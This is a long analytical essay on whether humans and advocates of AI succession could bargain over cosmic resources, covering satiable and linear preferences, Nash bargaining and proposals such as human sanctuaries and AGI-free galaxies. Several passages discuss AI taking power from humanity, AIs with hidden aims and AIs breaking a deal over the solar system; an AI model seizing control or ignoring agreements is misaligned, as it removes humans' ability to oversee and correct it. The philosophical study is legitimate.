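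## Can both camps get most of what they want?

A guarantee for humanity would require little sacrifice from successionists only if humanists would be content with a small share of the resources in space. Members of each camp differ in how much would satisfy them. Whether a bargain is possible depends largely on how fast each side's satisfaction grows with its share.

### Small wants and unlimited wants

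A moral view is *satiable* if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost fully. Someone who wants humanity to flourish for as long as the stars last might need one solar system, or on a generous estimate one galaxy, and care little about getting more. A view is *linear* if doubling the resources, used well, always doubles their value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which values a future by the total wellbeing of everyone in it. A successionist who wants AI to fill the universe with good experiences thinks in much the same way.

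A satiable view and a linear one are highly compatible. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine a society where most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians build their own utopia in all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

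In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) describes a possible common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it at any one time, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended and nature has recovered. He estimates that our civilisation could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows linearly with resources, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, so the utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving up this galaxy.

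Two views are *resource-compatible* when the same stock of resources can satisfy both almost fully. Their holders could divide the galaxies or share them. Forethought's example of sharing is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which would please both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "hybrid good", and it can be worth far more to both sides than half the galaxies each.

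Some disputes over succession can be settled by an arrangement that satisfies both sides. A successionist who wants wise AI systems to run the world and a humanist who wants people to live well could both get what they want in the same city, which makes handing control to AI easier to bargain over than human extinction. But if the humanist insists on human control and the successionist insists on AI control, they can't both get their way in the same galaxy, because only one of them can have the final say.

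Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply similar reasoning directly to humans and AI systems. They expect people could build digital minds that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. Such minds could copy themselves quickly, live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and do without housing or transport. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a strong case for giving it to the digital minds when energy was scarce.

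Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to these digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. They think it may also be at least 90% as desirable as the first from an ordinary human point of view. They offer the 90% as a judgement, without deriving it. It assumes digital minds would make the economy so large that a ten-thousandth of it would still be enormous wealth. Counted in galaxies, the human share would be about two million.

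Growth on this scale would also make it easier to be generous. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than today's, which would take about six doublings. Spending 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. In an extreme case, they argue, it might hardly matter whether a very rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. Successionists or AI successors might therefore leave humans a comfortable share without any bargain if they cared about humans even slightly, but however rich they became, they would leave nothing if they didn't care at all.

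### A worked example

Suppose humanists are fully satisfied with 0.1% of all resources, and the value they place on their share rises linearly from 0 for nothing to 1 for that 0.1%. For successionists, value rises linearly from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If the camps fight, each has a 50% chance of taking everything, so a fight has an expected value of 0.5 for each side.

If humans get a share *h*, the deal is worth *h* divided by 0.1% to humanists, up to a maximum of 1, and 1 − *h* to successionists. Humanists prefer a deal to a fight if *h* is above 0.05%, and successionists do if *h* is below 50%. The deals between those limits are the *bargaining range*, meaning those that both sides prefer to what they expect without a deal.

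| Outcome | Value to humanists | Value to successionists |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Humans get 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| Humans get 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 |
| Humans get 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Humans get 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

With a human share of 0.1%, humanists get everything they want and successionists get 99.9% of what they want. A larger human share would leave successionists with less without benefiting humanists, so the two sides only have shares between 0.05% and 0.1% to argue about. Successionists have little reason to fight over that range, because it is worth one two-thousandth of what they want.

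A deal can work even if the odds are uneven. If humanists have a chance *p* of winning, they accept any share above *p* times 0.1%, and successionists accept any human share below *p*. If *p* is 10%, both sides accept a human share between 0.01% and 10%. Humanists could get all they want if *p* is above 0.1%.

The trade requires only one side to be satiable. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance. An insurance company can easily absorb a loss that would ruin a customer, so both gain when the customer pays a premium for protection. Here the humanists are like the customer, and in return for safety they give up the chance to own the whole universe, which they don't much want.

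Humanists could always want more stars and still have room to bargain. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example of a logarithmic scale, on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. MacAskill puts the number of stars within reach at about 10²². Humanists might value one star or none at 0 and all of them at 1, with every tenfold increase in between adding the same amount. They would then value an even chance of everything the same as a guarantee of 10¹¹ stars, or roughly one galaxy, and 0.1% of the stars would give them 86% of the value of having them all. The bargaining range would stretch from one galaxy to half the reachable stars.

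### When both sides want everything

Some humanists are linear too. They might want as many human lives as possible, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars within reach could support something like 10³⁵ lives. If these humanists face linear successionists and each side is equally likely to win a fight, each will demand more than half of the resources, so no deal can make both sides better off than fighting.

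But fighting usually destroys something. If a war would ruin 10% of all resources, each side can expect only 45%, so both prefer any deal that gives humans between 45% and 55%. Their combined gain is the 10% that the war would have destroyed. If the humanists are satiable, a deal can nearly double what each side expects, even if the war would destroy nothing.

Two sides that value resources linearly can also gain from trade if they value different resources. In Tomasik's example, one party wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs planets rich in iron and carbon to make the steel. The other wants happy simulated minds and needs stars for energy. Each can give up what it needs less. Humanists might likewise want rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while AI systems mostly wanted energy. If planets made up 80% of what humanists valued and energy 80% of what successionists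 valued, with the other resource making up the rest, a complete swap would be worth 0.8 to each side, compared with 0.5 if they split both resources evenly. The two civilisations would then be neighbours in every solar system, which both might dislike.

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought doubt that trade between linear views would bring large gains, because they expect the best use of resources on such a view to be very specific and far better than almost any other use. If each side wants to fill the universe with one exact kind of thing, a mixture is unlikely to please either. In their example of a "narcissism of small differences", Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.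 By the same logic, two successionists who disagree about which minds should fill the universe may have less to offer each other than either can offer a humanist who wants one galaxy.

Successionists can be satiable too. Someone drawn to Faggella's image of the flame might be content with a magnificent AI civilisation in a small part of the universe. If 0.1% of the universe would satisfy them, even linear humanists could make a deal with them, at any human share between 50% and 99.95%. If both sides are this easily satisfied, any human share from 0.05% to 99.95% would be acceptable to both, and they would have little reason to fight.

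### Humanists who want more than a corner

The humanists in the 0.1% example want little and don't mind what happens elsewhere. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes people who come close to this. They need their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, and the rest of the future to contain nothing they find morally repugnant. He also describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors might seem empty of everything people now care about, even if nothing in it was offensive. He contrasts this view with Faggella's and thinks the two sides may have room to trade, though he doesn't say what they would exchange.

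Much depends on which kind of humanist is more common. People who want human values to guide the whole future have linear preferences, so one galaxy would be worth almost nothing to them. The polls don't show how many people feel this way. Most Americans in the Blue Rose survey rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, but they might not mind AI rule a billion light years away.

Other humanists object to succession anywhere, however much room humans have. This rules out a bargain only if the objection is very strong. If a secure human region is worth 1 to them and an AI civilisation anywhere subtracts *d*, then total victory is worth 1, a deal that gives humans 0.1% is worth 1 − *d*, and defeat is worth −*d*. An even bet between victory and defeat is worth (1 − *d*)/2, which is half as much as the deal if *d* is below 1. If *d* is 0.6, the deal is worth 0.4 and the fight 0.2.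 These humanists would demand at least 0.08% instead of 0.05%, but they would still bargain, because a fight would have an even chance of bringing about succession and leaving no humans.

If *d* is above 1, they would rather fight. They mind the existence of an AI civilisation more than the loss of humanity's own region. That position is hard to defend on humanist grounds, though someone who saw succession as a desecration might hold it. They could toss a coin with the successionists for the whole universe to avoid a war, but the losers would still have strong reason to fight.

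Humanists who are easy to satisfy now may also want more as they get richer. Forethought lists several wants that could keep growing. People might collect galaxies for their own sake, want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. Billionaires evidently have other uses for the rest, so it would be unwise to assume that humanity would be satisfied with 0.1%.

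Rivalrous goals are especially hard to accommodate. A humanist who wants humans to have the *leading* place in the future needs more than half of everything, or at least more than any AI civilisation has. If only a majority will do, no deal is possible with linear successionists who have an even chance of winning a fight, unless the fight would waste resources. Growth doesn't help, because only one party can have the largest share, however much there is to divide.

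Timing matters for the same reason. A person may value the first part of their wealth very highly and each later addition at a constant, much lower rate. If the camps bargained today, people like this might get most of what they wanted from the first part alone. Forethought warns that once they were very rich, they would value further gains linearly and be much harder to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that long reflection with superintelligent advisers could lead more people to linear views. Both points favour bargaining early, but they also mean that people who did so might come to regret it.

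Even a view with an upper limit on value can be linear in practice. MacAskill considers the view that the value of the universe *as a whole* has an upper limit. The universe is probably so large, and may contain so many other civilisations, that humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Within that small range, each extra galaxy adds about as much value as the last. An upper limit makes people easy to satisfy only if they apply it to what happens in our own part of the universe and set it low enough that our civilisation could get close to it.

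### Successionists who object to the corner

Some successionists think cruelty is likely in any region under human control, and they have evidence for this. According to Forethought, people now slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. They might do worse if they had power over digital minds.

This fear need not shrink the bargaining range. Suppose a successionist expects humans to use their whole share cruelly, and thinks a unit of resources used cruelly does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. Giving humans 0.1% of resources then forfeits about 10% of the value of an AI victory, instead of 0.1%. But without a deal, humans are as likely to win as the AIs, and a human victory would spread the cruelty everywhere. The successionist therefore still prefers any deal that gives humans less than 50% to a fight, whatever number replaces 100. Someone who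 fears human cruelty has a strong reason to confine humans to a small region by agreement rather than gamble on a war that humans might win.

Dividing resources between the camps is harder to accept for people who think that any cruelty, anywhere, ruins the future. MacAskill shows that a fairly ordinary view can come close to this, if it counts good and bad things separately and puts a modest ceiling on how much each can matter. On a natural version of this view, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends, about one star system's worth, is enough to lose more than half of the future's potential value. A successionist with this view could hardly accept a human region where even one solar system was used for cruelty. Humanists who demand that nothing repugnant happen elsewhere have the same problem with AI regions.

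These people could still bargain if the deal banned cruelty on both sides. Shulman and Bostrom think a ban on creating minds with superhumanly bad lives would belong in any policy both sides could accept, because humanity can thrive without creating them. Tomasik compares suffering in useful computer programs to pollution. Those who object could give up some stars or planets, and in return the others would use methods that cause no suffering but take slightly more resources. Most humanists would probably agree to a ban on cruelty without feeling they had lost anything. Successionists would want a way to check that humans obeyed it, but the presence of many inspectors might make a human region feel less human.

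Successionists who want humans gone for its own sake are harder to trade with. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to digital minds and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. But that utilitarian wants the resources rather than the extinction, and would lose almost nothing by leaving humans a ten-thousandth of them. The AI company researcher in New York who thought human extinction would be *fine* was expressing indifference, which also makes someone a good trading partner.

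If a successionist places an extra value *e* on human extinction, on a scale where all the resources in the universe are worth 1, a fight is worth (1 + *e*)/2 to them, so they accept only a human share below (1 − *e*)/2. With *e* at 0.5, the limit falls from 50% to 25%, which is still far more than the 0.1% that some humanists need. No division of space satisfies both sides once *e* gets very close to 1, meaning that the successionist values human extinction about as much as all the resources in the universe.

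### Which pairs can bargain

The ranges below assume that each camp has an even chance of winning and that the winner takes everything. They also assume that fighting destroys nothing, except where noted in the table. "Satiable" means fully satisfied by 0.1% of resources, with value rising linearly up to that share.

| Humanists | Successionists | Human shares that both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|
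| Satiable | Linear | 0.05% to 50% |
| Satiable | Satiable | 0.05% to 99.95% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | About one galaxy to 50% |
| Linear | Satiable | 50% to 99.95% |
| Linear | Linear, valuing the same resources | None, or 45% to 55% if fighting destroys 10% |
| Linear | Linear, valuing different resources | Depends on the swap; both can gain |
| Want people to live well under any government | Want AI to govern | No division needed; both can share the same region |
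| Want more than half of everything | Linear | None, or 50% to 55% if fighting destroys 10% |
| Satiable, but mind succession anywhere more than the loss of humanity's region | Linear | None |
| Satiable | Linear, expecting cruelty and minding it in proportion to its scale | 0.05% to 50% |
| Satiable | Think any cruelty ruins the future | None, unless the deal reliably prevents cruelty |
| Satiable | Linear, valuing human extinction half as much as all resources | 0.05% to 25% |
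| Satiable | Linear, valuing human extinction as much as all resources | None |

Each camp includes people from several of these rows, so a bargain might satisfy most of a camp but leave some members determined to fight. If nine in ten humanists would settle for a galaxy and the tenth would oppose succession anywhere, successionists could make peace with the nine. The tenth would have fewer allies and a worse chance of winning, but no more reason to accept the deal.

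## What ways of sharing the future have been proposed?

Most proposals divide space and reserve a region for humans. How much successionists would give up by reserving that region depends on how much space there is to divide. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship or signal that left today could never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. Like MacAskill, he estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. They contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

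Slower travel would reduce the number of galaxies within reach, because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about 20 million galaxies. Ord also assumes the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach.

Waiting also puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year, roughly one part in five billion of the total. A successionist who wants as many galaxies as possible can therefore compare how many they would lose by giving some away with how many they would lose by a delay.

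| Region reserved for humans | Share of everything within reach | Delay that would lose about as much |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | One star in 10²¹ to 10²³ | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| One galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | Three or four months |
| The Local Group (the 55 galaxies that gravity binds together, including ours) | 1 in 360 million | About 15 years |
| 0.1% of everything | 20 million galaxies | About 5 million years |

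### Keeping the solar system

The online post *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes permanently reserving a region for humans, on Earth or throughout the solar system. It assumes that AI stays under control and that humans will decide what fills the universe. They might choose biological humans much like us, or something much stranger, such as digital people. If digital lives were as good as biological ones and used far fewer resources, a future of digital people might be thousands or millions of times better. But the post argues that people can't judge this fairly if the answer might be that they should die, which it compares to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head.

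The author proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent home before discussing the rest of the universe. People who knew they would survive could then consider the case for successors on its merits. The author puts the number of reachable star systems at a septillion (10²⁴), which is 10 to 1,000 times Ord's count. The error doesn't matter, because one system is a negligible share of either number.

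The promise would remove only one bias, and only from people who believed it. Someone who fears for the species, or who likes the idea of humans among the stars, would be no more impartial than before. The promise also would not affect the motives that Kulveit thinks draw AI developers towards successionism. It would give successionists a fairer hearing but would not guarantee them any territory, since people might think it over calmly and still decide to fill the universe with humans.

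In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger then visiting Forethought as a scholar, proposes giving successionists much more. The blogger prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to permanent human rule. Humans would have full control of the solar system and "a big slice of resources", while AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values would decide how to use everything else. The division resembles Moorhouse and MacAskill's, in which people with common-sense views keep the Milky Way. Humans might accept it partly because distant galaxies take so long to reach that people who care little about the far future have little reason to want them.

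Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They would also need skill at philosophy, stable preferences and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. An early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process. That might work while the AIs were still governing Earth, but courts could not enforce a reversal once the AIs had reached another galaxy.

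The essay doesn't say how big a "big slice" is. One per cent would be 200 million galaxies. The essay also leaves the human region with little protection apart from the deal itself, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should follow moral truth when it conflicts with human wishes. AIs that shared this view and thought they had found a better use for the solar system would need another reason to leave it alone.

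Successionists could also lose more by giving up the solar system than the table suggests, because any AI civilisation would begin there. At the rate Ord gives, thousands of stars move out of reach every second, so a one-second delay would lose more stars than giving up the Sun. If AIs had to build their first large industries around another star and this took ten extra years, they would lose about 30 galaxies. That is still a tiny fraction of 20 billion, but a successionist would want the deal to let AIs use some of the solar system's materials before they left.

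*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that even AIs with a decisive advantage over humanity might leave us a reserve, because AIs trained on human writing might care about us as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to let such a civilisation die out.

### A galaxy without advanced AI

In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, Kaarel Hänni proposes giving humanists the option to move away. He asks anyone who might start a "foom", a process in which an AI rapidly improves itself or builds better successors, to make sure that every person now alive could choose to live in a galaxy without artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can think about as broadly as a human or better.

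People who chose to go would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adapted to the absence of everyone who stayed behind. One very capable AI would enforce the ban on AGI and otherwise keep out of human life. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect it, and its inhabitants probably couldn't see beyond it. AIs would have to avoid influencing anyone's choice and undo any earlier manipulation as far as they could. Ideally, they would ask the version of each person that existed before AGI whether to go.

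Hänni suggests isolating the galaxy by choosing one so remote that the expansion of space would hide all other intelligent activity. The settlers might have to spend a long time in cryosleep first. Ord estimates that expansion will take about 150 billion years to cut off every group of galaxies from its neighbours. New stars will still be forming then, so a planet like Earth could still have a sun. Anyone who woke earlier would have to rely on others not to settle nearby.

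Hänni is willing to change many of the details:

- The ban could last for 100 or 1,000 years instead of forever, so that people could think for longer before deciding whether to live with AI.
- A person could split into two copies, one of which would go while the other stayed.
- AIs could also prevent unwanted deaths, supply textbooks and new technology, or protect a democratic system. Hänni is wary of this, because each addition would greatly change human life.
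- Several galaxies could have different rules, and each person could choose among them.

Hänni estimates there are about ten reachable galaxies for every living person, so one galaxy for everybody who wants to live without AGI is a modest request. Ord's count gives about 2.4 per person, which doesn't change the conclusion. Hänni also thinks a foom will have failed badly unless each person gets at least a thousandth of an equal share, and that 100 people should then be able to have a galaxy of their own. That follows from his estimate of ten galaxies per person, but on Ord's count it would take about 400 people.

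Hänni doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks AI companies will build AIs that take power from humanity, and he would rather ban advanced AI and let humans slowly become more intelligent. He intends the proposal mainly as a test for optimists. Anyone who believes that a self-improving version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would treat humanity well should also believe that it could protect one galaxy for trillions of years, and should reconsider the first belief if the second sounds absurd.

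The proposal also rejects what Hänni calls "all-consuming forms of successionism". In his view, each living person could give rise to a whole world of projects, traditions and ways of thinking, and that world deserves far more respect than the worlds that merely possible people might create. It would therefore be wrong to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, even if the new beings were human.

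Total utilitarians will ask why a life already under way should count for more than an equally good new one. Hänni doesn't try to refute them, but suggests a pact in which people agree to respect one another's existing lives, since each wants that respect for their own. Living successionists have some reason to join. Hänni also allows that humans might one day conclude, after long reflection together, that replacement is right. Until then, he would treat any choice that left little room for anything human as probably catastrophic. This rules out replacing humanity everywhere, but it would let AIs have nearly the whole universe.

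### Humans first, AI later

The camps could also divide time, with humans in charge for a long period before any succession. Successionists would lose very little by waiting, because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach slowly. A delay of 1,000 years would lose about 3,000 galaxies, or one part in five million. By the figures in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a million years would lose 0.02%, 100 million years 2% and a billion years 20%. Ord therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

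The loss from delay looks much larger if you count the lives that people could have lived in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the stars powered computers that simulated people, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century.

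Bostrom nevertheless argues for caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can probably speed up or delay space settlement by only years or decades. Someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should therefore care much more about whether settlement succeeds than about when it starts. He calculates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

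Faggella's requirement that a successor be worthy fits this argument, because an unworthy one would waste everything. By Ord's figures, a successionist should accept a century's delay if it raised the chance of a worthy successor by more than one in 50 million. A hundred years of research on AI minds seems very likely to raise it by at least that much.

Bostrom points out that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry. If advanced technology could greatly extend their lives, each decade of delay would mean that many of them die before it arrives. Some humanists might therefore prefer an early handover and a secure home to another century of ordinary human government. A successionist like Verdon also has more reason to hurry if he wants to see the new civilisation himself.

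A humanist who cares only about people now alive might accept a 150-year delay followed by any future at all, but for one who cares about the species, a delay would only postpone the loss if humans had to die out afterwards. The parties could avoid this by combining a delay with a sanctuary. A 1,000-year delay and one galaxy for humans would leave successionists only slightly worse off than the delay alone.

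Under a fixed date, a reckless succession in the year 3000 would also count as better than a careful one in 2900. A test of readiness would suit people who want humanity to become wiser first, but whoever applied the test could postpone succession indefinitely.

### Heirs in case humans die out

Another kind of arrangement would let AI inherit the world only if humans were dying out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, start from the idea that humans are valuable in themselves. If there is no sentient life beyond Earth, the end of life here might be the end of all value in the universe. They therefore want people to try to prevent extinction, but also to prepare successors in case a slow disaster, such as climate change or an incurable virus, becomes unstoppable.

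The successors would be humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular people. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to replace her dying daughter. Each robot would acquire one person's character and habits, as well as their memories in the form of stories, images and sounds. An algorithm would help select the traits to pass on, favouring rationality and an aversion to harming others.

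There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether only young people should have successors, whether criminals should be excluded, and how to stop the rich from taking most of the places. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so people would have to build some in advance.

Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that such robots would be conscious in the way humans are. They think the robots would still preserve part of what is valuable about us, because the robots could behave morally and might even restart life from chemicals or help animals evolve into something like humans.

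The philosopher Alexandre Erler questions this in a reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. He asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote great books without being aware of it. A world of brilliant machines that experience nothing seems to him to have little value. He concludes that the plan would make much more sense with conscious successors, and so gives people a reason to study whether machines can be conscious.

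Erler describes the plan as an insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on keeping humans alive. The plan also gives little protection against a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot successors might stop one, but Erler replies that a network able to do that could presumably have saved the humans too.

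Conditional succession would suit almost every humanist, since it would take nothing from humans who survived. Successionists would get very little. If humans had a 10% chance of dying out from other causes, a successionist with a linear view could expect only a tenth of what they want, whereas a fight with even odds would offer half. Humanists might also be nervous about building the heirs in advance, since the heirs would benefit from a disaster. The arrangement is probably more useful as an extra clause in a larger deal, since even a humanist who rejects every other kind of succession might prefer a good heir to none if humans died out.

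### Sharing the same places

Humans and AIs could also live together under common rules. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one of the more promising routes to a handover is to give digital minds the same kinds of economic and political rights as people. Digital minds could then own property and vote, and no one would have to expel anyone.

However, giving AIs equal votes would soon put them in charge. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. Under majority rule, humans together would then have about as much influence as one voter in an electorate 100,000 times today's world population. Bentham's Bulldog welcomes this result and compares it to each generation passing power to the next.

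A democracy shared by humans and AIs would suit only humanists who don't insist on human control, and even they would want basic rights that no majority could take away. The camps could instead agree on separate human and AI chambers of government, each with a veto over certain subjects. But a human veto over how AIs used distant galaxies would be worth much more than a sanctuary for humans, so successionists would want something in return.

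### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What humans get | What AI successors get | Rules on entry and conduct | Main cost to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the solar system | Whatever humans later decide | Only humans may live in the sanctuary | One star system, plus any delay in leaving it |
| Bentham's Bulldog | The solar system and a "big slice" of other resources | Control of everything else | AIs must qualify first | An unspecified share of resources |
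| Hänni | One galaxy | In practice, the rest | Any living person may enter; no AGI except the enforcer; no outside interference | One galaxy in 20 billion |
| Long delay | Control until the delay ends | Control afterwards | No succession before the agreed date or test | One part in five billion for each year |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | Everything, for as long as humans survive | The Earth after human extinction | Heirs imitate selected people | Successionists get nothing while humans survive |
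| Equal rights | Rights and property, but few of the votes | The same rights and nearly all the votes | Open to both, under common laws | Humanists lose human control |

### Problems inside the borders

The solar system may be too small to serve as a sanctuary for humans. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 30 trillion times humanity's present power use, which Ord puts at about 12 trillion watts. But if power use rose by 2% a year, humans would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,600 years. They would also be vulnerable to any disaster that struck the entire system, whereas Ord notes that a civilisation with settlements around many stars is much more likely to survive. The Sun has only about five billion years left, while the smallest stars can burn for trillions. A few thousand neighbouring stars would be much safer, and would still be a tiny part of one galaxy.

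Humanists who kept the solar system would also keep the real Earth, with its graves, cities and oceans. In Hänni's plan, they would leave it for a carefully made substitute. Someone who wants humanity to continue might accept this, but someone attached to a particular village probably wouldn't.

"AGI-free" is also hard to define. Hänni asks whether people would be allowed to add artificial parts to their brains until those parts did most of the thinking, or to upload their minds to computers. He would like humans to be able to become much more intelligent, very slowly and with great care, but he can't write a rule that permits this and still bans AGI. He would let the enforcing AI interpret the ban. To enforce it, that AI would probably have to stay more capable than the humans forever, so the most powerful being in the galaxy would also decide what its inhabitants could become. A 100-year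 ban would be easier to write because its terms would have to make sense for only a century.

The inhabitants will also disagree among themselves. Some may later want AI doctors, and others may want to ban computers. Their children won't have chosen to live there, and they can't leave if expansion has cut the galaxy off. A sanctuary in the solar system could at least let people emigrate. More galaxies with different rules would suit more people, but a commenter on Hänni's post fears that humanity might split into a million or a billion separate worlds and lose its unity. The commenter would prefer to shield people from unwanted contact with AI while keeping them in touch with other humans.

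Each side may also care about what happens in the other's region. Commenters on *Sanctuary for Humans* discuss a system that gives everyone a share of the universe. If 0.1% of people wanted to do something, they could do it in their own share even if 95% strongly objected. They might torture copies of a politician they hated, or play violent games against opponents who could feel pain. One commenter suggests a few general laws that would apply everywhere.

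Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to accept AI control of distant space as long as nobody uses it for anything as horrific as giant torture chambers. Some permitted uses might horrify them too. If the AIs decided that the best future contained enormous numbers of lives barely worth living, many humans would feel they had made a terrible deal. Bentham's Bulldog admits that people might make serious moral mistakes in the human region, but accepts that risk in exchange for good values elsewhere.

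Hänni's plan allows no outside interference, even if the people in his galaxy became fascists, were about to kill themselves with engineered viruses or ran a vast torture operation. This would protect humans from successionists who used cruelty as an excuse to invade. But the plan would be unacceptable to a successionist who thinks any cruelty, anywhere, ruins the future.

The enforcing AI could be part of a compromise, since it would already be in the galaxy and powerful enough to stop torture. The two camps would have to agree in advance on what counted as torture, and Hänni notes that some people would include factory farming. If the AI closed the farms, many inhabitants might feel that successionists were still governing them.

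## How large a share would each side get?

The proposals for sharing the future would give humans anything from one star system to hundreds of millions of galaxies. Many successionists and humanists would prefer any of these to a fight, so the two sides would have to agree on one. Economists call this the bargaining problem.

Bargaining theorists begin with the default, which they call the disagreement point. A deal needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about the default by refusing, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position because it loses little by walking away.

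### Two rules for dividing the gains

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives an example in which Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man scores every object by its value to him. Under Nash's rule, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9, a gain of 5.

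Nash's rule is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. Here the product is 12 × 5 = 60. If Bill also gave Jack the box, Jack's gain would rise to 6 and Bill's would fall to 8, and the product would be only 48.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- The parties never settle for a deal when another would be better for both of them.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
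- The scale on which each party scores outcomes makes no difference. If Bill doubled all his scores, the swap would be the same.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still included it.

He proved that only the product rule meets all four. The last condition is the most controversial. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the condition that a party should not end up with less when new options become available and the other side's best possible outcome stays the same. Nash's rule sometimes breaks this condition.

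Only one rule meets the new set of conditions. It gives both sides the same fraction of their best attainable gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. A side's best attainable gain is the most it could get from a deal the other side would still accept.

Either rule could be used to advise an arbitrator or to predict what the two sides would agree to. Part of the support for Nash's rule as a prediction comes from a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something. Kıbrıs reports a proof that the more patient the players are, the closer they come to Nash's division. This is relevant here because people who plan for billions of years ought to be patient.

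### How the human share depends on human power

In the earlier example, 0.1% of all resources would fully satisfy humanists, successionists want everything, and the winner of a fight takes all. Let *p* be the humanists' chance of winning and *h* the human share under a deal.

Without a deal, humanists can expect a value of *p*. With one, they get *h* divided by 0.1%, or 1000*h*, so they gain 1000*h* − *p*. Successionists can expect 1 − *p* without a deal and 1 − *h* with one, so they gain *p* − *h*. Nash's rule looks for the *h* that maximises

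(1000*h* − *p*) × (*p* − *h*).

This product is zero at *h* = *p*/1000, where humanists gain nothing, and at *h* = *p*, where successionists gain nothing. It forms a symmetrical arch between those points, so it peaks halfway, at almost exactly *p*/2. But humanists have no use for more than 0.1%, so a larger share would only take resources from successionists. Humans therefore get *p*/2 or 0.1%, whichever is smaller.

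Humanists get a share equal to about half their chance of winning, up to the 0.1% they need. They therefore get 0.1% whether their chance is 50% or 5%. Their share begins to shrink only when their chance falls below about 0.2%. With a chance of 0.05%, they get about 0.025%, a quarter of what they want. With no chance, they get nothing, because successionists already expect everything and humanists have nothing to offer them.

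| Humanists' chance of winning | Human share by Nash's rule | Human share by Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Just under 0.1% |
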